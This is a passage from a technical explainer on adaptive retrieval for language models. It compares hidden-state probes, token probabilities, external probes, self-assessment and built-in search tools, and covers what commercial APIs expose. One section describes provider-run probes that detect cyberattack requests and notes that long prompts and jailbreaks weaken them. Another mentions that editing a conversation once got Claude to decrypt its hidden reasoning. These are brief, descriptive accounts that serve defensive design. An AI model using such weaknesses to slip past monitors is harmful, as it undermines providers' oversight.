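| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The hidden-state probe was excellent at detecting wrong answers that weren't based on any association with the subject, but poor at detecting those based on a false association. An adaptive system using this probe would probably search for Brenda Johnston's birthplace but could easily skip the search for Obama's. Mistral-7B had similar scores, 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones.

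The last row of the table supports the view that the probe detects the difficulty of the question. Page views, which are public, came within 0.06 of the hidden state on unassociated errors. A designer whose users ask about people and places could therefore get much of the probe's benefit by looking up the subject's page views.

Popularity fails as a predictor where associated errors are common. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so the probe tends to miss the kind of error that made up nearly three in ten. Among the least popular subjects, only about one error in a hundred was of this kind. A service that gets mostly mainstream questions is therefore likely to have more undetected errors than a test on obscure facts would suggest.

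Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only secondarily whether the result is true. Part of that finding follows from their method, because they selected associated errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, which made some internal resemblance inevitable. But they found the same resemblance when they disturbed parts of the network they had not used to sort the answers. An AUROC of 0.69 also shows that associated errors and correct answers are not identical inside the model.

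### What hidden states add to the visible text

Once a model has begun to write, there is another rival to the probe: a classifier that just reads the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared the two on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Each predictor had to judge whether the final answer would be correct, using only attempts that had stated no answer in the first 48 tokens:

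| Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 |
| A simple word-based classifier | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned language model reading the text | 0.770 |

The hidden-state probe predicted much better than token probabilities, but no better than a good text-based predictor given the same words. The text-based predictor was sensitive to how attempts were graded, however. When Kirin graded each attempt by its first answer instead of its last, that predictor's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

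Kirin then collected 1,164 harder questions to test the role of difficulty. Token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as the number of rules, gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone gave 0.683. Together they reached 0.734. The gain of 0.053 from adding the hidden states had a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero, so the gain may not be real.

The cleanest way to control for difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The probe gave the right attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, which difficulty cannot explain. But the word-based classifier managed 75%, so the difference was also visible in the text. Most of the probe's success came from pairs in which the wrong attempt reached its conclusion sooner, so it may have been detecting how early an attempt concluded.

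The result is also hard to generalise. On grade-school maths problems, the probe chose correctly in only 53% of pairs, which is compatible with guessing. The figure for a sister model was 57%, which is also inconclusive.

Only a system that reads a draft, like Probing-RAG, could use this kind of signal, because both attempts start from the same prompt.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests an even simpler alternative, a classifier using ten features of the visible text. It matched or beat the hidden-state probes when models wrote their own answers. Hidden states did have an advantage in a task where the text offered no clues. A model had to judge a statement about where an ant ended up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 0.70, while a score from the model's output reached 0.59. On long paths,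 which the model could not follow, both were close to chance. Designers of systems that write drafts should try a classifier on the drafts before adding a probe.

### What they add to the model's confidence

Token probabilities are the other alternative that needs little compute. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much a linear probe adds to them when predicting the model's loss at each token, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Across 14 models, adjusting for the model's highest token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector removed 60.3% of the correlation between the probe's score and the loss, so most of what the probe detected was available from the output.

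The correlation that remained after the adjustment varied widely between models. It was 0.31 for Mistral 7B but only 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the two have the same number of layers and the same vector length. Need probes can still work on that Llama model. Sun and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.93 with it on their tool benchmark, but there the task was to predict failure, which is a different problem from predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article.

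Carmichael also applied these probes, without retraining, to reading-comprehension, medical and general-knowledge questions. The probe and the model's confidence were each used to flag the 20% of answers that looked worst. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, errors that only the probe flagged made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. The paper's summary describes this as catching about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses.

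A monitor that flags answers at random would catch about as many errors as the probe. If the confidence score catches 35% of the errors, a second monitor that flags 20% of answers at random will catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13% of all errors. Carmichael calculated the same 13.0% for a random monitor on ordinary text with GPT-2, where the probe caught 14.9%. The question sets have no matching random baseline, so the one-in-eight figure does not show that the probe adds anything there.

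On the hardest test, a set of fluent falsehoods that models stated with high confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56 for the three models tested, little or no better than guessing. A retrieval system would most need a second signal for these errors, since the model's own confidence gives it no reason to search.

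## Why can the method not be used on a model behind a closed API?

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that Probing-RAG works only with open models, because some APIs restrict access to hidden states. An API lets a customer's program send a prompt to a provider's computers and get a reply. If a model is available only through an API, its weights and hidden states stay on those computers.

Every probe takes a hidden state **h** as its input, so training and using one both require access to **h**. A customer of an API-only model can still grade its replies to label which questions need outside information, but has no hidden states to pair with those labels. Even with a probe that someone else had trained, the customer would need the hidden state for each new question.

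Methods without a trained probe also need access to the hidden states. SeaKR compares the hidden states of 20 answers. CtrlA has to change the hidden states as well as read them, because it adds its honesty direction to them.

### Why a probe cannot move to another model

Even if a provider started returning hidden states, a probe trained on an open-weight model would still not work on them. The two models' vectors may differ in length, and when the lengths match, the same position may not encode the same information in both.

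A two-dimensional example shows why. The first worked example had a hidden state of (2, −1), and a probe with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1 gave it a score of 0.82. Let the model choose between two next tokens, A and B, by taking the dot product of the hidden state with one set of weights for each. Now rotate the hidden state and both sets of token weights clockwise by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (y, −x):

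| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (2, −1) | (−1, −2) |
| Weights for token A | (3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Weights for token B | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Score of token A | 5 | 5 |
| Score of token B | 0 | 0 |
| Need according to the original probe | 0.82 | 0.03 |

Both models give token A a probability of 99.3%, and they will agree on every other input too, so no test of their text or token probabilities could tell them apart. But the probe predicts that only the first model needs a search.

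The same thing works at full size. If **R** is a rotation and a layer reads the hidden state through a matrix **W**, then

(**W** **R**ᵀ)(**R** **h**) = **W** **h**,

because **R**ᵀ**R** leaves every vector unchanged. Each layer that adds to the hidden state has its output rotated in the same way. Models such as Llama and Qwen also rescale the hidden state by its overall size between steps, which a rotation does not affect, and any further scaling of individual numbers can go into the next matrix. Training has no reason to prefer one rotation to another. In 2,048 dimensions, a random rotation leaves the old probe direction with a typical cosine of only about 0.02 to the correct one, so the old probe would rank questions almost at random.

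Rotating the probe as well, to (0.5, −1.5), restores the score of 0.82. But finding the rotation requires hidden states from both models for the same inputs, and two separately trained models differ by much more than a rotation. A model and its fine-tuned version differ less, because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. That is probably why familiarity features found in a base model still affected refusals in its chat version. An external probe, described earlier, avoids the problem by using the open-weight model's hidden states to predict the other model's errors.

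### What token probabilities leave out

Some APIs return token probabilities, but these can't fully replace the middle-layer hidden states that a probe reads. The model calculates the probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, and many different middle-layer states can lead to the same last one. Suppose two questions produce the middle-layer states (2, −1) and (2, 3), and the later layers use only the first number. The token probabilities will be identical, but a probe with weights (0, 1) and b = 0 will give the two questions scores of 0.27 and 0.95.

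Whether a model needs a tool could well be information of this kind. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, probes often detected that the model needed a tool when its decision did not reflect that need.

An API doesn't reveal the whole last hidden state either. It typically returns probabilities for at most 20 candidate tokens, which is too few to determine a vector with thousands of entries.

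Carmichael measured how much information is missing from such a view of the output when the target is different, namely the model's loss at each token. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation between a linear probe's score and the loss was 0.514. Adjusting for the highest token probability reduced it to 0.289, and also adjusting for the entropy of all the token probabilities reduced it to 0.211, so a fuller view of the output recovers more of the probe's signal but not all of it. Carmichael then trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's hidden state, which provides more information than a list of top tokens. In models with a strong signal, the middle-layer probe still had information that this network did not capture.

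In other models, the hidden states added little. Carmichael compared versions of Pythia, a family of research models trained by one recipe. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with an adjusted correlation of about 0.10, while six other configurations kept correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the three weak models, the signal was present early in training and then faded, even as the model got better at predicting text. The customer of an API-only model can't tell how much the hidden states would have added, because that varies by model and can't be measured without them.

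### What the APIs return

None of the three largest providers' documentation offers hidden states in readable form. What it does offer varies by model:

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Only with reasoning off, which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow | None through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Optional on Google Cloud; may depend on the model |
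| Reasoning | Summary | Summary or nothing | Summary or nothing |
| Response prefix | No option in the GPT-6 guide | Rejected with an error | Unclear |

With OpenAI's models, access to token probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide from November 2026, tells developers to remove any request for them unless reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms that Astra doesn't support log probabilities. A designer who wants them from Luna has to turn reasoning off, which may make the answers worse. It also changes the model's errors, so a detector tuned with reasoning off may not suit the same model with reasoning on. OpenAI has a setting that generates a summary of the reasoning.

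Anthropic offers a version of its API for programs written for OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that this version accepts requests for token probabilities but ignores them and always returns an empty field. No setting returns Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers can get either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text, which is the default for Claude Fable 5.2. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the reply may trigger a refusal. Customers pay for every token of the hidden reasoning, so the bill shows roughly how long the model reasoned.

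Gemini returns only its final output by default, but developers can turn on summaries of its reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"). Google calls these summaries synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts. The documentation for the software library Pydantic AI describes an option to request log probabilities from Gemini and links to Google's instructions.

Anthropic and Google send something closer to the model's internals, but they encrypt it. Each reasoning step from Gemini comes with what Google describes as an encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state. Claude's responses include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning text. The customer's program sends the encrypted data back in the next request so the model can continue from them. The customer can't train a probe on these data, because well-encrypted data look random to anyone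 without the key.

API access used to be wider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Claude 4 models return summaries instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once called response prefixes a "powerful technique", but they cause an error with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

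Probe&Prefill therefore does not work on Claude Fable 5.2, because the customer can neither read the hidden states needed to compute the score nor put the chosen sentence at the start of the reply. Forcing a tool call, which could replace the hard prefix, also causes an error, although the customer can still forbid tool calls. The lack of a prefix is the smaller obstacle, because a program with a good need score from another source could run the search itself and put the documents in the prompt, as Probing-RAG does.

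Even then, Claude Fable 5.2 checks whether earlier parts of a conversation have changed when a program sends back encrypted reasoning. The program would get an error if it inserted new documents into the original question and returned the old reasoning blocks. It can instead add the documents in a new message, or start again without the old reasoning.

### Providers can probe their own models

The restriction applies to customers, not to the provider. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. These probes detect misuse rather than a need for retrieval, but they show that a provider can run probes on a large commercial model at scale.

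The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it was prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, with two thresholds:

- below the lower threshold, the system accepts the request;
- above the upper threshold, it treats the request as an attack;
- in between, it asks the language model.

Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. A retrieval system could work the same way. It would answer directly when the need score is low, search when it is high, and use a more expensive check only when the score is in between.

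The main difficulty was long inputs. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over tokens dilutes a brief signal. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 40-token prompt the average is 2, and the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt the average is −0.99, and the attack goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead of the average:

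score = max over tokens of **v**₁ · **y**(t) + … + max over tokens of **v**ₖ · **y**(t),

where **y**(t) is the hidden state of token t after a small network has processed it, and each **v** is a trained direction. Another version averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, which makes it less sensitive to a single stray token. Either design could also replace the averaging in Probing-RAG, which has the same weakness.

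Changes in the kind of input remained a problem. The new designs helped with long prompts but did not fully eliminate the drop in performance on multi-turn conversations or on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A provider's need probe would also have to handle whatever customers ask, a much wider range than trivia questions.

A provider could train such a probe and return its score with each reply, without revealing any hidden states. Letting customers supply their own probes would be riskier, because a customer who knows the score, **w** and b can calculate **w** · **h**, which gives one equation about **h**. With 2,560 probes whose weight vectors are linearly independent, a customer could solve for all 2,560 numbers in a hidden state the size of Qwen3-4B's.

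### Open weights and hosted models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its hidden states. Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, returns them for every layer when one setting is turned on. SGLang, a program for serving models to many users, has a similar option.

The main difficulty with running an open model is the hardware it needs. At two bytes per weight, Llama-3.3-70B's weights alone take up 140 gigabytes of memory, more than many single data-centre chips hold. Gemma-2B fits on an ordinary graphics card but answers far fewer questions correctly.

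The method also cannot be used on an open-weight model rented from a hosting company that returns only text. The customer could download the weights, but the hidden states for each question stay on the host's machines. Some research services provide access to hidden states. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project in the United States, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their hidden states remotely. A business that needs steady capacity would more likely rent machines and run the serving software itself.

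Sending hidden states also takes far more data than sending text. Probe&Prefill reads 94,720 numbers from Qwen3-4B for each question. At two bytes each, they take up about 190 kilobytes, while a 200-token answer takes up roughly one. A million questions a day would produce about 190 gigabytes of hidden states. Running the probe next to the model and sending only its score avoids this.

### Why providers keep internals private

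Anthropic says it hides Claude's reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which is training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some groups do this without permission on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. The resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic added the check on earlier messages because people had found that editing a conversation could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic also mentions privacy, since a shared transcript could otherwise expose private information in the reasoning.

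That explanation covers only reasoning text, but the concern about distillation applies at least as strongly to hidden states. A copying model could learn to match the original's hidden states at every layer, which gives it much more to learn from than the words alone. Hidden states could also reveal some of the weights. Multiplying the last layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix of weights gives the scores of all the candidate tokens, so someone with enough pairs of these hidden states and scores could solve for the matrix.

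Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold hidden states, because a rival that copies a model cheaply can undercut its maker. It is hard to say how much each motive matters. Neither would prevent a provider from returning a single score for the model's need for outside information, since that score would be of little use for copying the model.

### What the choice of model costs

A designer has to choose between a model whose hidden states a probe can read and one that may answer better. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, a perfect benefit probe got a model to 65 right answers with 20 searches. If an API-only model gets 75 right by searching every time, it gives ten more right answers for 80 more searches. At OpenAI's search price, those searches cost $0.80, or 8 cents for each extra right answer, before any difference in the cost of running the models. Many services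 would pay that, and with a real, imperfect probe the open-weight model would get fewer than 65 right.

The value of avoiding searches also depends on the price of the API-only model. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For a million questions a day, each with 100 tokens of input and 200 of output, the daily costs would be:

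| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | $110 | $2,200 |
| One search per question | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Saved by skipping half the searches | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Saving as a share of the total | 49% | 41% |

The figures are based on short answers and exclude the charge for the fetched text, which would make searching more expensive. If GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, its answers would cost more than $50,000 a day, and skipping half the searches would save only about 8% of the total. Good search decisions therefore save the largest share of the bill with cheap models that answer briefly. Luna is one such model, and it still provides token probabilities when its reasoning is off.

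## What can be done when only the API is available?

Without access to a model's hidden states, a customer can try to predict the model's need labels from another model's hidden states, the wording of the question, any token probabilities the API returns, the model's answers to questions about its own confidence, or the agreement between its repeated answers. The customer can also turn on the provider's search tool and let the model decide whether to search.

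### An external probe

An external probe reads an open-weight model and predicts the failures of the API-only one:

1. Send questions with known answers to the API-only model, with no search tool, and grade the replies.
2. Run the same questions through an open-weight model and store the hidden state of the last prompt token.
3. Train a probe to predict the grades from those hidden states.
4. For each new question, run the open-weight model first, and search if the probe's score passes the threshold.

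This probe reads hidden states from the same open-weight model in training and in use, unlike a finished probe moved to a new model. Only the labels come from the API-only model. If the provider replaces its model, the customer has to collect new labels but can keep the stored hidden states.

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, tested this on commercial models. They collected graded answers to about 14,500 questions from nine models, using MMLU-Pro (exam questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). To choose a layer of the open-weight model, they calculated

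J = ‖**μ**₁ − **μ**₀‖² / (V₁ + V₀),

where **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ are the average hidden states for questions the target model got right and wrong, and V₁ and V₀ are the total variances within the two groups. A high J means that the groups are far apart relative to their spread. They then compressed each hidden state to 100 numbers and applied logistic regression. The last row shows their best classifier that used only the question's text. The figures are AUROC:

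| What the classifier reads | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.826 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.802 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.852 |
| Question text only | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.781 |

The choice of open-weight model matters a lot, and size is a poor guide to it. Qwen3.5-35B beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and Nemotron Nano did worse than the text classifier. Probing the right outside model can work better than probing the target itself. A probe on Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states predicted GPT-OSS-120B's success with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.804 for a probe on GPT-OSS-120B's own hidden states.

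These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in a retrieval system, because mixing easy and hard collections makes prediction easier. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 exam questions correctly and 40% of 1,000 expert questions. A score based only on which collection a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. When Varshney and colleagues left Humanity's Last Exam out of training and tested on it alone, their full system, a neural network that combines several sets of hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.64. No text classifier scored above 0.55. The labels also cover many failures that a search would not fix, such as faulty programs, because the aim was to choose between models rather than decide when to retrieve.

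The running cost was small. Processing each question with the open-weight model added 0.76% to the bill and 0.79% to the response time.

An older version of the idea needs no training. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) took the answer from GPT-4 and used the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence. They measured how accurate GPT-4 would be if it answered only the questions with the highest confidence, averaged over every possible cut-off. Random confidence would score 73.5%, which is GPT-4's overall accuracy. Asking GPT-4 for its confidence scored 80.5%, Llama 2's probabilities scored 82.1%, and a mixture of the two scored 83.4%. Llama 2 could help because questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other.

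An external probe loses the part of the signal that is specific to one model. That part was small when Ashuach and colleagues compared models of similar size. It could be larger when a small open-weight model stands in for a much larger one, because the small model may not have learned a name that the larger one learned well. The probe would then trigger searches that the larger model does not need.

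### The question alone

A classifier that reads only the question needs no language model at the moment of decision, or at most a small one, as in Adaptive-RAG. Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tried 27 features of the question, including the Wikipedia page views of the people and places it mentions, how often their names appear in a large text collection, and whether the question asks for a count, a comparison or a yes or no. They trained classifiers on these features to decide when Llama-3.1-8B should search. Averaged over the six collections that Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used, the results were:

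| Rule | Right answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | 0 |
| Search once | 38.4% | 1.00 |
| Page views | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| Question type | 38.2% | 0.79 |
| Stored self-assessments | 38.8% | 0.79 |
| Perfect choice | 47.1% | 0.67 |

The features saved about a fifth of the searches without losing accuracy, but they captured almost none of the gain that perfect choices would give. Most of the saving came from TriviaQA, where the page-view rule searched for only 15% of questions, compared with 93% on the other five collections. Llama-3.1-8B did better on TriviaQA without searching, so a rule that rarely searches does well there.

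The stored self-assessments are worth trying with API-only models. Marina and colleagues asked the model in advance to rate how much it knew about each entity and saved the scores, so the system only has to look them up when a question arrives. This recovers some information about the particular model but requires one request per entity.

Popularity rules depend on the chosen threshold. *When to Retrieve* (2024) found that the best threshold for Llama-2-7B made it retrieve for 99.86% of questions, so the rule was barely adaptive. Another drawback raised in the paper was that popularity scores existed only for one dataset, PopQA, but page views now provide a similar score for any subject with a Wikipedia article.

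A classifier that sees only the question cannot distinguish two similar questions when the model knows the answer to only one of them. It is still the right baseline for more elaborate methods, as *Probe, Don't Prompt* (July 2026) shows. There, a probe on a small open-weight model replaced calls to GPT-3.5 that identified which of 49 news sources a question referred to. The probe found exactly the right set for 90.9% of 2,556 questions, compared with 80.9% for GPT-3.5. But checking whether each source's name appeared in the question scored 88.0%.

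The probe's whole advantage over GPT-3.5 came from 301 questions for which the correct set of sources was empty. GPT-3.5 always named a source, so it got all of them wrong, but its prompt had not been written with empty sets in mind. On the remaining questions, GPT-3.5 led by 91.7% to 90.6%. The task was also limited to choosing where to search after the system had decided to search, so it did not test whether a probe can predict when a search is needed. The result shows that a probe on a small local model can take over a routine decision from an API, but it provides no evidence on whether the probe can predict a closed model's errors.

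### Token probabilities

If the API returns token probabilities, the customer can have the model draft an answer without searching and treat low probabilities as a sign of doubt. In the tests by Marina and colleagues, the model answered 39.4% of questions correctly with a rule based on the most uncertain token in the draft, slightly more than with any of the question-only rules in the table. The rule required 1.8 model calls per question, because the model had to write a second answer whenever the rule triggered a search.

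Probabilities can be much more informative than the confidence a model states. For Llama 2 70B, Shrivastava and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.74 for the probability of the chosen answer and 0.55 for stated confidence. But their questions were multiple-choice, so a single token gave the whole answer. In free text, a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence differently. With OpenAI's current models, turning reasoning off to get the probabilities may also lower accuracy more than the search decisions raise it.

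### Asking the model

Customers can ask a model how confident it is through any API, but the answers tend to be coarse. In the study by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, on half of the questions, so no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that half. Adding Llama 2's probabilities with a weight of only 0.001 helped because it broke the ties.

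More questions give a finer signal. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let the model answer and then put about 50 yes-or-no questions to it, such as whether it could explain its answer. The probability of "yes" for each question became one input to a linear classifier, which they trained on graded answers. The classifier works like a probe, with replies in place of hidden states. They compared it with simpler signals on mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (Code Contests), in AUROC:

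| Task and model | One confidence question | Agreement of ten samples | Semantic entropy | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Code Contests, GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Code Contests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread after grouping those with the same meaning. The follow-up classifier was trained on labels, which gave it an advantage over a single confidence question. These tasks also have little to do with missing facts. On factual questions, a classifier trained on SQuAD for Llama 3 70B reached 0.90 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.83 for agreement among samples. A hidden-state probe scored only 0.49 in the same test, but the probes of Sun and colleagues carried over well to new question sets,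 so this hidden-state baseline may have been weak.

If the API hides the probabilities, the customer can estimate them by asking each follow-up question several times and counting the replies. Sam and colleagues simulated this with GPT-3.5, and AUROC fell by less than 0.02. But asking fifty questions five times each takes 250 requests per decision, although they can run at the same time.

Frequent model updates are a problem for all these classifiers, but some have worked on models other than the one they were built for. A classifier trained on the replies of Llama 3 8B reached 0.83 on the 70-billion-parameter version. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) also found that a logistic regression built for one model worked well on others when the dataset stayed the same.

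The customer can instead train a different model to judge the answers. Xiao and colleagues trained one such model on graded answers from eight models. On MMLU it predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 from prompting for a percentage. The judged models have open weights, but the method uses only their text, so it would also work on an API-only model.

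Except for asking the model in advance how confident it is, all of these methods require a draft answer, so they cannot save the compute used to generate it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The customer can also send the same question several times and search if the answers differ. If five attempts at the date of the Poison album give 1990, 1990, 2000, 1990 and 1988, the agreement is 60%, and a system that requires 80% would search. This needs no training data, but with five samples the score can take only five values, which leaves little room for tuning the threshold.

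In the GPT-4 tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, comparing five samples scored 82.8%, between the scores for Llama 2's probabilities and the mixture. Combining all three signals scored highest, at 84.6%. The ten-sample scores near 0.50 in the table above look much worse, possibly because long solutions rarely match word for word, even when they reach the same result. A system should therefore extract the final answer, or group answers by meaning, before comparing them.

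Like SeaKR, this method misses errors that the model makes every time, which a trained external probe might catch.

### Four signals in the same system

Most of these comparisons stop at prediction. Sun and colleagues went further and let three other signals take the place of the hidden-state probe in Probe&Prefill, with Qwen3-4B and the same 2,250 test tasks. One was the confidence the model stated, from 0 to 100. Another was the probability that its reply would begin with a tool call. For "self-ask", they asked whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability of "No". Each cell gives the accuracy and, in brackets, the tool calls per task, from the most generous setting to the strictest:

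| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 91.1% (0.99) | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) | 74.7% (0.29) |
| Self-ask | 88.6% (0.95) | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) | 77.5% (0.36) |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% (1.03) | 89.5% (1.03) | 89.5% (1.03) | 82.4% (0.52) | 78.2% (0.36) |
| First-token probability | 86.7% (0.94) | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) | 75.2% (0.32) |

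At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe beat self-ask by 3.3 points. Stated confidence had so many tied scores that three settings gave the same result, and the next setting halved the number of calls. A designer therefore could not use stated confidence to get 0.75 calls per task.

The probe's advantage nearly disappears at very low call rates. Linear interpolation between its last two settings gives about 79% at 0.36 calls per task, close to the 78.2% for stated confidence.

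Of the three substitutes, only stated confidence works with every API, since the others use token probabilities, which some APIs don't return. The table may understate how well it works, because a 4-billion-parameter model is probably a poor judge of its own abilities. Sun and colleagues did not test an external probe in the same system, which would be the most useful comparison for a customer of an API-only model.

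### The provider's search tool

Providers also sell search as part of the API. The customer adds the search tool to the request, and the model decides whether to use it and can write its own queries. This approach needs no labels, second model or threshold.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) audited the built-in search of five commercial products with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half asked about widely known facts, and half asked about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was, to the researchers' knowledge, after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and for only 2 of the 200 questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right, so its search tool worked well when the model used it. On 90 of the 152 news questions where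 it did not search, it replied that it had too little information, although it could have searched.

Mistral's result is partly due to its prompt, which said to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a fault in the test program. The researchers could not reliably detect searches by the other two products, from Google and Anthropic.

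The good results for GPT-5 mini and Grok also depend on wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and only one of the other questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each product by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it wrongly skipped the search. These two products scored 0.83 to 0.85 with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 without one. The test also leaves out the hardest cases for adaptive retrieval, which are old but obscure facts. For example, the name of a small football club's coach in 2015 is neither news nor common knowledge, and nothing in the question's wording indicates that the model may have it wrong.

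Models with a search tool also search when no search can help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a Wikipedia search tool and a balanced set of answerable and unanswerable questions. "What is the capital of Georgia?" counts as unanswerable because it could mean the country or the American state. Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7% to 47.7%. Overall, the share of correct responses rose by only about three points, while the cost per correct response doubled. Raising o4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high nearly tripled its cost per correct response, and its overall accuracy slipped from 60.4% to 60.0%.

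A search can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up a correct unaided answer in 33% to 40% of cases after receiving an unreliable search result. The test had only 90 questions and deliberately supplied bad results, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that retrieval can harm strong models, as it harmed Gemma-2B.

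The customer also gives up control over the search itself. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) compared the official search tools with its own search program. The official tool improved GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16% but reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 42%, and the providers disclose too little to explain why. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) could not analyse Gemini's built-in search because the search tool does not show the results it finds.

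A compromise is to include the search tool in the request only when an external probe or a question-only classifier gives a high score. The model would still write its own queries. This works even where the API rejects response prefixes and forced tool calls.

### What 1,000 questions would cost

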